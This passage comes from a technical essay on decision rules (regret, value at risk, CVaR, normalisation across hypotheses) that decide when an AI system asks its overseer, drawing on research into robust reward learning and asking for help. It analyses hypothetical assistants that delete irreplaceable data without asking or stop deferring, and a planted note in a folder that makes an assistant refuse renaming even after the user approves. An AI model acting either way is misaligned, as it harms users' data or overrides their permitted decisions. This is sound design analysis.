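| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Check first | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 14,999 |
| Bolder option | 20,000 | −20,000 | | 20,000 |

The robot checks when it has three options. With four, it continues without checking, even though it never takes the fourth. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the same objection, and Savage compares this behavior to that of a customer who chooses duck over chicken on learning that the butcher also has geese. Savage replies that nobody claims the rule finds the best option, only that it is sometimes a useful rule of thumb.

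In the cupcake example, the reversal happens because the robot can't take the bolder option after checking. If it could, checking would yield 15,001 when one cake is broken, and its maximum regret would return to 4,999. In the shared-folder example, the assistant can take whichever option turns out to be best after asking, so the regret from asking stays at 1 however many options the designer adds. The problem would return if an assistant gained new options that it could take without asking but not after asking.

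A designer could also fix the list of options used to measure regret. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) allows that list to differ from the options actually available. Maximin and expected loss don't need this precaution because adding an option never changes how they rank the others.

### Weighting the regrets

Halpern and Leung propose a compromise that takes evidence into account. Each hypothesis has a weight between 0 and 1, and the most credible one has a weight of 1. The system multiplies an action's regret under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's weight, then chooses the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary minimax regret. As evidence accumulates and the weights of all but one hypothesis fall towards zero, the rule approaches minimising expected loss.

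Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this is 90% if one cupcake is broken and about 35% if ten are, so the weight of the ten-broken hypothesis falls from 1 to about 0.39. The maximum weighted regret of continuing is now about 3,900, compared with 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues.

Suppose the assistant in the shared folder uses its posterior as the weights, divided by 0.90 so that H1 has a weight of 1. The greatest weighted regret is then about 0.16 for renaming the files, about 33 for deleting the archive, and 1 for asking in either case. The assistant would therefore rename the files and ask about the archive, as it would under expected loss.

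But the weighted rule is applied to each hypothesis separately, without adding up the weighted regrets. If the designer split H3 into 100 equally probable versions that differ only in who needs the record, each would have a weighted regret of about 0.33. That is below 1, so the assistant would delete the archive, although the total probability of disaster would still be 3%.

### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is a measure from finance. At a level of 95%, it is the smallest loss that the outcome exceeds with a probability of at most 5%. For any level $\tau$,

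$$\text{VaR}_\tau(a) = \min\{\ell : P(L(a,h) \le \ell) \ge \tau\}$$

VaR at the 95% level leaves out the worst 5% of outcomes. Renaming the files has a 10% chance of a loss of 2, so its VaR is 2. Deleting the archive has a 3% chance of a loss of 1,000, so its VaR is 0. In both cases, asking has a VaR of 1 and refraining has a VaR of 5. An assistant that minimises VaR therefore asks before renaming the files but deletes the archive without asking.

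The 95% agreement threshold gives the same verdicts for the same reason. The system acts alone if it assigns at least 95% probability to the action losing no more than a question would. VaR accounts somewhat for small losses, since an assistant wouldn't ask about a file name that could lose at most 0.8. But once the dissenting hypotheses have less than 5% of the probability, their losses no longer matter.

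A VaR rule can also lead to different decisions depending on how a task is divided. Suppose two archives each have an independent 3% chance of being a record. The VaR of deleting either one is 0, but the chance that at least one is a record is 5.9%, so the VaR of deleting both is 1,000. The assistant would therefore delete both without asking if it considered them one at a time, but would ask first if it considered them together.

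A coherent risk measure never assigns two combined risks a higher value than the sum of their separate values. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) starts from the fact that value at risk (VaR) generally fails this condition. This failure is especially problematic for AI agents, which often carry out a task as a long series of small steps.

### Conditional value at risk

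Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst stated fraction of cases. In Case 2, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 3% in which the assistant deletes a record and another 2% in which deleting loses nothing. The average is therefore

$$\frac{0.03 \times 1000 + 0.02 \times 0}{0.05} = 600$$

The 2% has to be there to make up the full 5%. Acerbi and Tasche warn that different definitions of expected shortfall can give different results when losses jump from one value to another, as they do here. Averaging every loss at or above the VaR of 0 would give 30, and averaging only those above it would give 1,000. A formula that works for any distribution, with $f$ as the fraction and $(x)_+$ meaning $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, is

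$$\text{CVaR}_f(a) = \min_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma + \frac{1}{f}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L(a,h)-\sigma)_+\big]\Big)$$

The next table gives each rule's score for proceeding, followed by its verdict. Asking always scores 1, and refraining scores between 4.5 and 5.

| Rule | Case 1: renaming files | Case 2: deleting an archive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | 0.2, rename | 30, ask |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 0.4, rename | 60, ask |
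| CVaR, worst 5% | 2, ask | 600, ask |
| Greatest regret | 2, ask | 1000, ask |
| VaR at 95% | 2, ask | 0, delete |

Under CVaR with any fraction above 20%, the assistant can rename the files on its own but must ask about the archive. No fixed agreement threshold can produce both results.

### The worst posterior within a limit

CVaR has a second interpretation that explains why it lies between the expectation and the worst case. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes it as the expected result under the worst distribution that multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $1/f$. For the worst 5%, the limit is a factor of 20, so the probability of H3 can rise from 3% to 60%, and the expected loss of deleting the archive becomes 600. For the worst 50%, the probability can only double to 6%, which gives an expected loss of 60.

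If the fraction is 100%, the opponent can't change anything, and CVaR equals the expected loss. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) notes that CVaR approaches the greatest possible loss as the fraction shrinks towards zero. But at any fixed fraction, a sufficiently improbable hypothesis still has little influence. If H3 had a probability of one in a billion, the opponent could raise it only to 20 in a billion, and the assistant would delete the archive.

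A designer can use this to choose the fraction. If the posterior might understate a hypothesis's probability by a factor of up to 20, CVaR over the worst 5% covers the error. But the reweighting affects only events with nonzero probability, as *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) points out, so it can't help with a hypothesis the system has never considered.

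In the setting of Chow's rule, where every mistake costs $L$ and a question costs $c$, CVaR amounts to a change in the price of a question. The opponent can multiply the probability of error by $1/f$, so if $c$ is less than $L$, the system should ask when the agreement mass $p$ satisfies

$$p < 1 - \frac{fc}{L}$$

This is Chow's rule with $fc$ in place of $c$. With $f = 5\%$, renaming the files requires 97.5% agreement and deleting the archive requires 99.995%. A designer could get the same results from the expected-loss rule by reducing the penalty for asking a question to one-twentieth of its value. CVaR makes more of a difference when the safer options also carry risks.

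### When pessimism discourages asking

Giving the worst hypotheses more weight makes a system ask more in the shared folder example, but only because the overseer there is never wrong. Suppose again that the user in Case 2 is wrong one time in 20, and that the assistant follows the answer. The expected loss from asking is then 1 + 0.05 × 1000 = 51 if the archive is a record, and 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.25 if it isn't.

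| Rule | Ask and follow the answer | Keep the archive | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | 2.7 | 4.85 | Ask |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 4.2 | 5 | Ask |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 31 | 5 | Refrain |
| Greatest loss | 51 | 5 | Refrain |

The more pessimistic rules make the assistant keep the archive without asking, because the user might tell it to delete a record. An assistant that minimises its maximum regret stops asking once the user's error rate passes 0.4%, compared with about 11% under the expected-loss rule. A designer who adopts a pessimistic rule to encourage deferral could end up with a system that defers less.

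### CVaR over reward functions

Researchers had long used CVaR for risks such as accidents and price changes, where the objective is known and chance affects the outcome. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, applied it to uncertainty about the objective itself. Their method, BROIL, starts with a posterior over reward functions, which a system might infer from human demonstrations. It then looks for the policy that maximises

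$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

Here $\psi$ measures how well policy $\pi$ does under reward function $R$, and CVaR is the average of $\psi$ over the worst fraction of reward functions. The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where only the tail counts, to 1, where only the expectation counts. Brown and colleagues chose CVaR over VaR partly because VaR ignores rare catastrophes and partly because finding the best policy for VaR is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Their CVaR version is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. They kept some weight on the expectation because a system that considers only the tail can become far too cautious, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

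In the first test, a factory can either replace a machine's parts at a fairly predictable cost or do nothing, which is usually cheap but becomes riskier as the machine ages. The policy with the best expected performance never replaces anything. The policy optimized only for the worst 1% of outcomes always replaces the parts of the oldest machines and sometimes replaces those of younger ones. Policies that give some weight to both goals sacrifice a little expected performance for a large improvement in the tail.

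BROIL has two versions. In one, $\psi$ is the total reward the policy earns. In the other, which Brown and colleagues call baseline regret, $\psi$ is that total minus what the demonstrator would have earned under the same reward function. Baseline regret compares the system with a human instead of the best possible policy, so it isn't regret in Savage's sense. Subtracting the demonstrator's total also cancels any constant added to all the totals under one reward function, which could otherwise change which hypotheses look worst.

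In a grid of white and red squares, a single demonstration crossed only white squares, which suggested that red was worse but not by how much. The policy with the best expected reward took a shortcut through red. With all the weight on the tail, the baseline-regret version avoided red completely, while the total-reward version still crossed one red square because a long walk over white squares could also lose a lot of reward. The baseline-regret version seems the better choice where the human's behaviour is known to be safe, since it treats any departure from that behaviour as a risk.

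BROIL needed a complete model of the task and a limited number of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended it to continuous movement in environments the system doesn't know in advance. At each training step, the method finds the reward functions under which the current policy does worst and gives them more weight in the next update.

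They tested the new method on a simulated robot that collects rubbish and a simulated arm that reaches for a target. In both tasks, the few comparisons between human demonstrations were not enough to determine the reward function. The table compares the new method with one that uses the same kind of posterior but optimises only for the average reward function.

| Average per run | Average reward only | Expectation and CVaR |
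| --- | --- | --- |
| Pieces of rubbish collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Steps in the area the robot should avoid | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Steps with the arm at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Steps with the arm in an area of unknown value | 13.5 | 1.7 |

The robot became more useful as well as safer. The demonstrations had left open whether the human valued collecting rubbish or staying in the white central area, and the average reward function gave the two about equal weight. Under many of the individual reward functions, staying in the white area was bad in itself, so a robot that did only that would have scored poorly, and collecting rubbish was a better hedge. On the Atari game Boxing, the method scored 23.9, and the best of five other methods scored 1.7.

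The comparison is somewhat generous, because Javed and colleagues reported the best value of $\lambda$ for the rubbish task and for Boxing. A user who doesn't know the true objective couldn't choose $\lambda$ that way. Training also became unstable when nearly all the weight was on the tail. In one navigation task, $\lambda = 0$ gave worse results than $\lambda = 0.2$ on both the expectation and CVaR.

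Neither method lets the robot ask. It hedges by avoiding the red squares or the area of unknown value, which is a form of refraining. A designer could add asking as another action with a penalty, as in the shared-folder example, but these experiments don't show how often a robot would then ask.

### Regret in training

Minimax regret can also help before deployment by reducing the chance that a system learns the wrong objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this in video games where a mouse searches a maze for cheese. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn the same reward. Only a small share of the mazes distinguish the two goals.

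Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average reward over a fixed set of mazes. Real training is never perfect, so they assume it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the distinguishing mazes make up no more than $\varepsilon$ of the training set, training may produce a mouse that always pursues the wrong goal, because failing in all of those mazes lowers its average reward by at most $\varepsilon$.

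The second theorem concerns training that minimises the greatest expected regret over all the mazes. A mouse that can see which maze it is in could behave optimally in every one, so the greatest regret can be as low as zero. A mouse whose greatest regret is at most $\varepsilon$ falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best reward in each maze. It therefore does almost as well as possible after deployment, however rare the distinguishing mazes were in training.

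In practice, an adversary algorithm searches for mazes in which the mouse has high regret and trains it on those more often. If the mouse always runs to the corner, mazes with the cheese elsewhere soon dominate its training. Regret guides the adversary better than low reward, which could lead it to choose mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese and so learns nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that training to maximize the lowest reward can still produce the wrong goal.

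The experiments compared ordinary training with training against several adversaries in three games. In two of the games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless about 10% of the mazes distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, 1% was enough for every adversarial method tested. The strongest method used an adversary that could edit mazes and knew the highest possible reward in each. It remained robust in all three games even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

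That adversary had information that real developers usually lack. When it instead had to estimate regret from the best score so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. High scores in the distinguishing mazes were hard to reach by chance, so the estimates were poor and the adversary chose the wrong mazes.

The theorems don't establish when a deployed system should defer. This kind of training takes the maximum over environments, using one correct reward function that the developers already know. The assistant in the shared folder has to consider several hypotheses about what the user wants and take the maximum over those, without being told which is right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train the system in situations that separate the two goals and reward it correctly there. For the assistant, this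 would require training examples in which the folder is a permanent record and deleting it is marked as a mistake. If the developers never thought of such folders, the assistant could still reach Case 2 with H3 unresolved, and would need a separate rule for deciding whether to ask.

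## When the size of the harm is itself in dispute

Expected loss, minimax regret and CVaR all rely on the loss of 1,000 that deleting the archive would cause under H3. An agreement threshold doesn't use that number, which is an advantage if the assistant can't observe anything that shows how a loss under one hypothesis compares with a loss under another.

Suppose the designer divides every loss under H3 by 1,000.

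| Case 2 | H1 or H2 (0.97) | H3 (0.03), original | H3 (0.03), divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | 0 | 1000 | 1 |
| Refrain | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

With the original figures, deleting has an expected loss of 30 and asking has one of 1, so the assistant asks. With the divided figures, deleting has an expected loss of 0.03 and asking has one of about 0.97, so the assistant deletes the archive. Dividing by any number above about 31 has the same result. The agreement mass for deleting is 97% with either set of figures. If H3 is true, the user would make the same choices under both sets, because losing the record is still 1,000 times as bad as answering a question.

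### What choices can reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) establishes how much different kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, can reveal about a reward function. If a person compares pairs of outcomes and always picks the better one, multiplying the reward function by a positive number changes none of their choices.

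Choices between gambles also show how much more one outcome matters than another. Someone who would answer a question to remove a 0.1% risk of losing a record, but not to remove a smaller risk, treats losing the record as 1,000 times as bad as answering the question. But these choices still don't determine the scale or the zero point. In a task with many steps, the zero point can shift through "potential shaping", which adds a bonus when the system enters a state and subtracts it when the system leaves. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that potential shaping and positive scaling together correspond exactly to multiplying the total reward by a positive constant and adding another constant.

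The scale of the losses matters when a system adds up losses from several hypotheses, each with its own arbitrary scale. If the system has a single objective, changing the scale doesn't change the best policy.

People's mistakes can reveal the scale. In a common model of human choice, a person picks the better of two options with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta g}}$$

where $g$ is the gap in value between the options and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses. If $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2. The error rate therefore shows how large each gap is, and Skalse and colleagues found that these noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. But if $\beta$ is unknown, halving it and doubling every gap predicts the same choices. The method also depends heavily on people making mistakes in exactly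 this pattern.

The solution is simpler in the shared folder case because answering a question takes the same minute of the user's time whichever hypothesis is true. If that minute matters equally under every hypothesis, the designer can use it as the common unit of loss. Dividing the losses under H3 by 1,000 would then mean that the user's time matters 1,000 times less if the folder is a record, which is hard to believe. The objection is more serious when the hypotheses differ on what matters at all.

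### Lavaland and the choice of a zero point

The zero point does not affect a system that minimises expected loss, but it does affect one that plans for the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this when they tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a simulated world.

In Lavaland, a designer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contain 5% lava, which Alice forgot to consider. In the harder versions, the robot sees only 50 numbers describing each square, not the terrain type.

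The robot treats Alice's reward function as evidence, samples several reward functions from the resulting posterior, and plans for the least favourable one. Because the training map had no lava, some of the sampled functions penalise lava heavily, so the robot tends to go around it. It entered lava less often than a robot that followed Alice's function literally. Both robots did worse when her function relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

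Taking the worst case separately for each square worked much better than taking it for the whole path. The whole-path method needs a single sampled function that captures the worst case for every type of terrain, and a small sample may not contain one.

The difficulty with the zero point also arises in Case 2 if nobody can answer questions. The designer could measure losses relative to keeping the archive or relative to deleting it.

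| Option that counts as zero | Worst case if the assistant deletes | Worst case if the assistant keeps | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the archive | 1000 | 0 | Keep |
| Deleting the archive | 0 | 5 | Delete |

The user is the same in both rows. The worst-case planner in effect applies a unanimity rule: it chooses the option that counts as zero unless the other is better under every hypothesis. The designer may have set that default by accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the same effect in Lavaland, where subtracting one action's features from those of every other action makes the robot prefer the action whose features were subtracted.

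They tried three reference points:

- *The starting state.* The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure what Alice wants.
- *The average features of the training behaviour.* The robot tries to encounter the same mix of terrain as it would have in training.
- *The other available paths.* The robot looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every sampled reward function, which roughly adjusts for how much reward the map offers.

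The training average worked best as a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training map, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Regret uses another reference point, the best option under each hypothesis.

Choosing a reference point still doesn't set the scale of the reward functions. If one sampled reward function were 1,000 times as large as the others, its penalties would usually be the worst, and the robot would plan almost entirely around that function.

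Worst-case planning also makes a robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids unfamiliar lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) added such questions. For each environment in a new batch, the human picks the candidate reward function that leads to the best behaviour. Until the answers resolve the uncertainty, the robot either plans for the worst case or subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward. The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100.

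### Putting rival hypotheses on one scale

Moral philosophers face the same problem when they ask how to act without knowing which ethical theory is right. One proposal is to weight each theory's verdict by its probability and choose the option with the best average, as the expected-loss rule does. But Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that if one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much influence.

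A shared unit can make this worse. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of total utilitarianism, which judges a world by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which judges it by the mean. If someone assumes that the two theories agree about the value of worlds with one person, total utilitarianism almost always determines the choice in a world of billions, even if the person thinks that theory is much less likely to be true. If they instead assume that the theories agree about worlds with $10^{100}$ people, average utilitarianism almost always determines it.

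The paper therefore compares methods that make some statistical feature of the theories equal.

| Method | What it makes equal under every theory |
| --- | --- |
| Range | The gap between the best and worst options |
| Max-mean | The gap between the best option and the average |
| Mean-min | The gap between the average and the worst option |
| Variance | The average squared distance from the mean |
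| Mean absolute deviation | The average distance from the median option |
| Mean absolute difference | The average gap between any two options |

It tentatively favours variance. The aim is "equal say", meaning that equally probable theories should have equal influence on decisions.

Applying the range method separately to each decision removes the stakes entirely. When the only options are proceeding and refraining, the better one has a loss of 0 under each hypothesis and the worse one has a loss of 1. An option's expected loss is then 1 minus its agreement mass. With asking as a third option, deleting the archive has a rescaled expected loss of 0.03, compared with 0.19 for asking and 0.97 for refraining, so the assistant deletes it. The variance method leads to the same choice.

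*Statistical normalization methods* rejects this narrow version partly because it can't treat any decision as more important than another. The narrow version can also recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A in three separate choices. The paper prefers a broad version that equalises the theories across all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by each decision's probability before the agent had any evidence.

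The broad version can give the right verdict in Case 2, but the verdict oddly depends on how common such cases are among the assistant's decisions. Suppose one in 1,000 of its decisions resembles Case 2 and the rest resemble Case 1. The average range under H3 is then about 3, and the rescaled expected loss is about 10 for deleting the archive and about 0.2 for asking, so the assistant asks. If half its decisions resemble Case 2, the average range under H3 is 501, the rescaled expected loss of deleting falls to 0.06, and the assistant deletes the archive. An assistant that often handles irreplaceable archives would therefore be less careful with them.

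Ecoffet and Lehman tested related methods on versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley from a group of people towards one person. Under utilitarianism, everyone harmed counts, while under a rival theory only people harmed by the agent's own intervention count. In one method, Nash voting, each theory has a budget for votes, which are weighted by the theory's probability. In a single decision, the more probable theory won no matter how many people were on the track, a weakness that agreement thresholds share.

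Variance voting did respond to the number of people. But when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that neither theory would choose, the agent often switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Doomsday scored so low under utilitarianism that equalising the variances shrank the theory's preference between the other two options.

These problems may have no complete solution. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which discusses several of the same methods, if a method never picks an option that every theory considers worse than another, then either one theory dictates the result or irrelevant options can change it. The post also reports that a search found no clearly superior method.

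There is also a case for not equalising at all. *Statistical normalization methods* considers the objection that fairness is owed to people, not to theories, so a theory on which little is at stake should have little influence. The objection seems even stronger for H1 and H3, which concern one user's wishes. If a mistake under H3 really would be worse, giving H1 and H3 equal influence would hide that difference.

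An assistant may do better to learn the scale from choices that people make while uncertain about the objective, a possibility that Ecoffet and Lehman mention. The designer could ask users whether they would want the assistant to check with them if there were a 3% chance that an archive was a permanent record, and then repeat the question with lower chances. If most users want it to check at 3% but not at 0.1%, they treat losing a record as between 33 and 1,000 times as bad as answering a question. Choices made under each hypothesis separately do not provide this comparison.

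### Pascal's mugging

Even if the designer finds a common scale, an extremely improbable hypothesis can determine the system's decisions if it implies an enormous loss. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. You don't believe the stranger, but if you give the promise any chance of being kept, a large enough reward makes handing over the wallet the choice with the highest expected value.

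The same can happen to an assistant that reads files. Suppose a note in the shared folder warns that renaming any file will cause a loss of $10^{15}$, and the assistant thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that this is true. The expected loss from renaming is then a million, so the assistant asks the user, who replies that the note is nonsense and tells it to go ahead. But if users are wrong about such things one time in 10,000, the expected loss from renaming is still about 100. The expected loss from leaving the names alone is about 4.5, so the assistant still refuses to rename the files.

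The argument has four premises:

1. The assistant chooses the option with the lowest expected loss.
2. There is no limit to the loss that a hypothesis can claim.
3. The assistant gives some probability to every hypothesis it can't rule out.
4. That probability falls more slowly than the claimed loss rises.

Anyone who can invent a hypothesis can therefore make any action look unacceptable. The fourth premise is plausible because adding a zero to the loss in the note makes the claimed loss ten times larger but hardly makes the claim ten times less believable.

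Decision theorists call the general view behind this *fanaticism*. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines it as the claim that, for any finite benefit and any probability above zero, having that probability of getting some larger benefit is better than getting the smaller one for certain.

The essay also illustrates a positive argument for fanaticism with a series of trades. Each trade makes a happy life ten times longer and lowers the chance of getting it by 0.1%. Every trade looks like an improvement, and if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C should be better than A. After about 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of living for $10^{50{,}000}$ years and will almost certainly die soon. The person could have stopped with a more than 99% chance of living for ten billion years. Anyone who thinks stopping is better has to reject either one of the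 trades or the principle that C is better than A whenever B is better than A and C is better than B.

### Replies to the mugger

One reply rejects the second premise and sets a maximum loss. If the maximum is 10,000 and asking a question counts as a loss of 1, a hypothesis with a probability below one in 10,000 can't justify a question by itself. But the system then ignores any harm beyond the maximum, so destroying a thousand records might count as no worse than destroying ten. Kosonen (2022) shows in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that if the value of an outcome is the sum of its value to each person, bounded theories recommend some gambles that are better for no one and worse for some. The designer also has to choose the units for the maximum. Giving every hypothesis the same maximum would be a form of range normalisation, with the same drawbacks.

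Another reply is to reject the fourth premise and assign lower probabilities to hypotheses with larger claimed losses. If the probability of a loss $L$ is at most $k/L$, the expected loss from any one such hypothesis is at most $k$. A hundred hypotheses could still contribute $100k$ in total, so the probabilities have to fall faster when there is no limit to how many hypotheses someone can invent.

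The system also discounts true warnings of large dangers, which is a serious drawback for a system meant to avoid disasters. A warning of a loss ten times as large would need at least ten times as much evidence to become equally probable.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, offer a related reply that keeps ordinary decision theory. They argue that a tiny probability of a great reward can be discounted if there are many symmetric possibilities that nobody has mentioned. For example, leaving the files alone might trigger the disaster in the note. The reply is weaker when the evidence favours one side even slightly, because an enormous loss makes a slight difference in probability matter. It gives no reason to ignore H3, since old archives are sometimes permanent records and there is no equally plausible story in which keeping one destroys something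 irreplaceable.

A system could also ignore any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cutoff. Like an agreement-based rule, it would then disregard a small amount of dissent, however large the possible harm. But it would treat two almost equally probable hypotheses very differently if they fell on opposite sides of the cutoff. According to *Why I'm a fanatic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alternatives to fanaticism often break transitivity, the principle that connects the trades, or separability, the principle that a decision shouldn't depend on things it can't affect.

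Philosophers disagree about which drawback is worst. The post accepts fanaticism as less bad than the alternatives. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) argues for a more moderate view, on the grounds that fanaticism is extremely counterintuitive.

The assistant can handle Case 2 without settling this debate. H3 has a probability of 3% and a claimed loss of 1,000, so capping losses at 10,000 or ignoring probabilities below one in a million would not change the verdict. Either rule would also let the assistant disregard the note. The mugging is therefore a good reason to limit how much stakes can count, but a weak reason to ignore them altogether.

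Some agreement-based rules have this problem too. A 95% threshold avoids it, because the note changes the agreement mass by only a billionth. Under unanimity, the note blocks the renaming, and would do so even if it claimed only a trivial loss.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that a system may be able to avoid disasters without measuring harm at all. At each step, the agent receives an input, then acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action or at least a usually safe one. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it throughout. The agent never observes these payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own, rather than the gap from the best option.

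The goal is for total regret to approach zero as runs get longer, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of steps. A low average regret per step wouldn't be enough, because a small risk at every step adds up.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general, even with a mentor who is always safe. Their proof divides the inputs into many sections, and asking the mentor about one section teaches the agent nothing about the others. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and far fewer than 10,000 questions. The agent has to guess in most sections and chooses wrongly about half the time. If a wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000, the chance of getting through the whole run safely is about one in 270,000.

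Success becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent gives each policy in the class a weight and reduces the weights of those that predict the mentor's answers badly. It then works as follows:

1. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor and updates the weights.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with higher weights.
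3. It looks for a similar earlier input on which the mentor took the action that this policy recommends.
4. If it finds one, it takes the action. If not, it asks.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor's action on an input $x'$ is $\pi^m(x')$ and the payoff is $\mu$, then for every input $x$,

$$\big|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

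Here $L$ is a constant (not a loss), and $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ is the distance between the inputs. Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is therefore at most slightly more dangerous than doing what the mentor would do now. If the agent acts alone only within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a relevant earlier input, each mistake adds a risk of at most $L\varepsilon$. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ for longer runs makes the total risk approach zero.

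Without local generalisation, a single mistake could make disaster certain. Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then succeed while asking few questions, even when the mentor's policy is easy to learn.

### When actions have lasting effects

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe and earns no reward for being useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where an action can make some situations permanently unreachable.

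Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. Many earlier guarantees avoided this problem by comparing the agent with a policy that started from the agent's current situation. By that standard, an agent that has ruined its prospects still does well if it makes the best of what is left. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same place, let each follow its own path, and compare their total rewards.

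They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step approaches zero, as does the share of steps in which it asks the mentor for help, even if it never encounters the same situation twice. Since the agent never observes payoffs, its behaviour can't depend on them. Its guarantee against catastrophe therefore holds at once for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including functions chosen after the run ends. The proof chooses payoffs that track where the agent's actions lead, which shows that the agent ends up in situations about as good as the mentor's. If the total regret in the catastrophe model is at most $R$ over $T$ steps, the shortfall in reward is at most $(T+1)R$.

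This is a strong answer to the problem of disputed harm. The same agent would satisfy two people who disagree about how dangerous each action is, as long as each thinks that similar situations carry similar risks.

The number of questions the algorithm asks is a serious drawback. The guaranteed share of steps spent asking shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving that share requires a run about four million times as long. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs to measure the similarity between situations perfectly, observe everything relevant and know in advance which policies the mentor might be following.

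### Where the stakes come back in

The algorithm doesn't calculate the harm, but its guarantee still depends on the harm through $L$, which limits how sharply danger can rise between similar situations. If an action is safe in one situation and certain to cause catastrophe in another only 0.01 away, $L$ must be at least 100. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but the bound on its regret grows in proportion to it, so anyone relying on that bound for a run of a given length needs to estimate $L$.

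Suppose the user has already let the assistant delete 50 old archives from the shared folder, all of which had copies elsewhere. The archive in Case 2 has a similar name, size and age but no copy. If the measure of similarity leaves out whether a copy exists, the assistant will treat the archive as familiar and may delete it without asking. To prevent this, a designer has to know that the existence of a copy matters far more than the name, which is a judgement about stakes.

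The results also give little support to agreement thresholds. The algorithm asks about an unfamiliar input even if every policy in the class recommends the same action, whereas a 95% threshold lets the assistant delete the archive despite a 3% chance of disaster.

The work does support letting an overseer judge the harm in cases unlike any the overseer has already decided. This suits a system whose estimates of harm are unreliable and whose overseer is competent and has time to answer. But an assistant that ignores stakes can't limit its questions to high-stakes cases, so it would ask about renaming an unfamiliar type of file as readily as about deleting the only copy of a record.

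## Setting a mass cutoff from a tolerable probability of catastrophe

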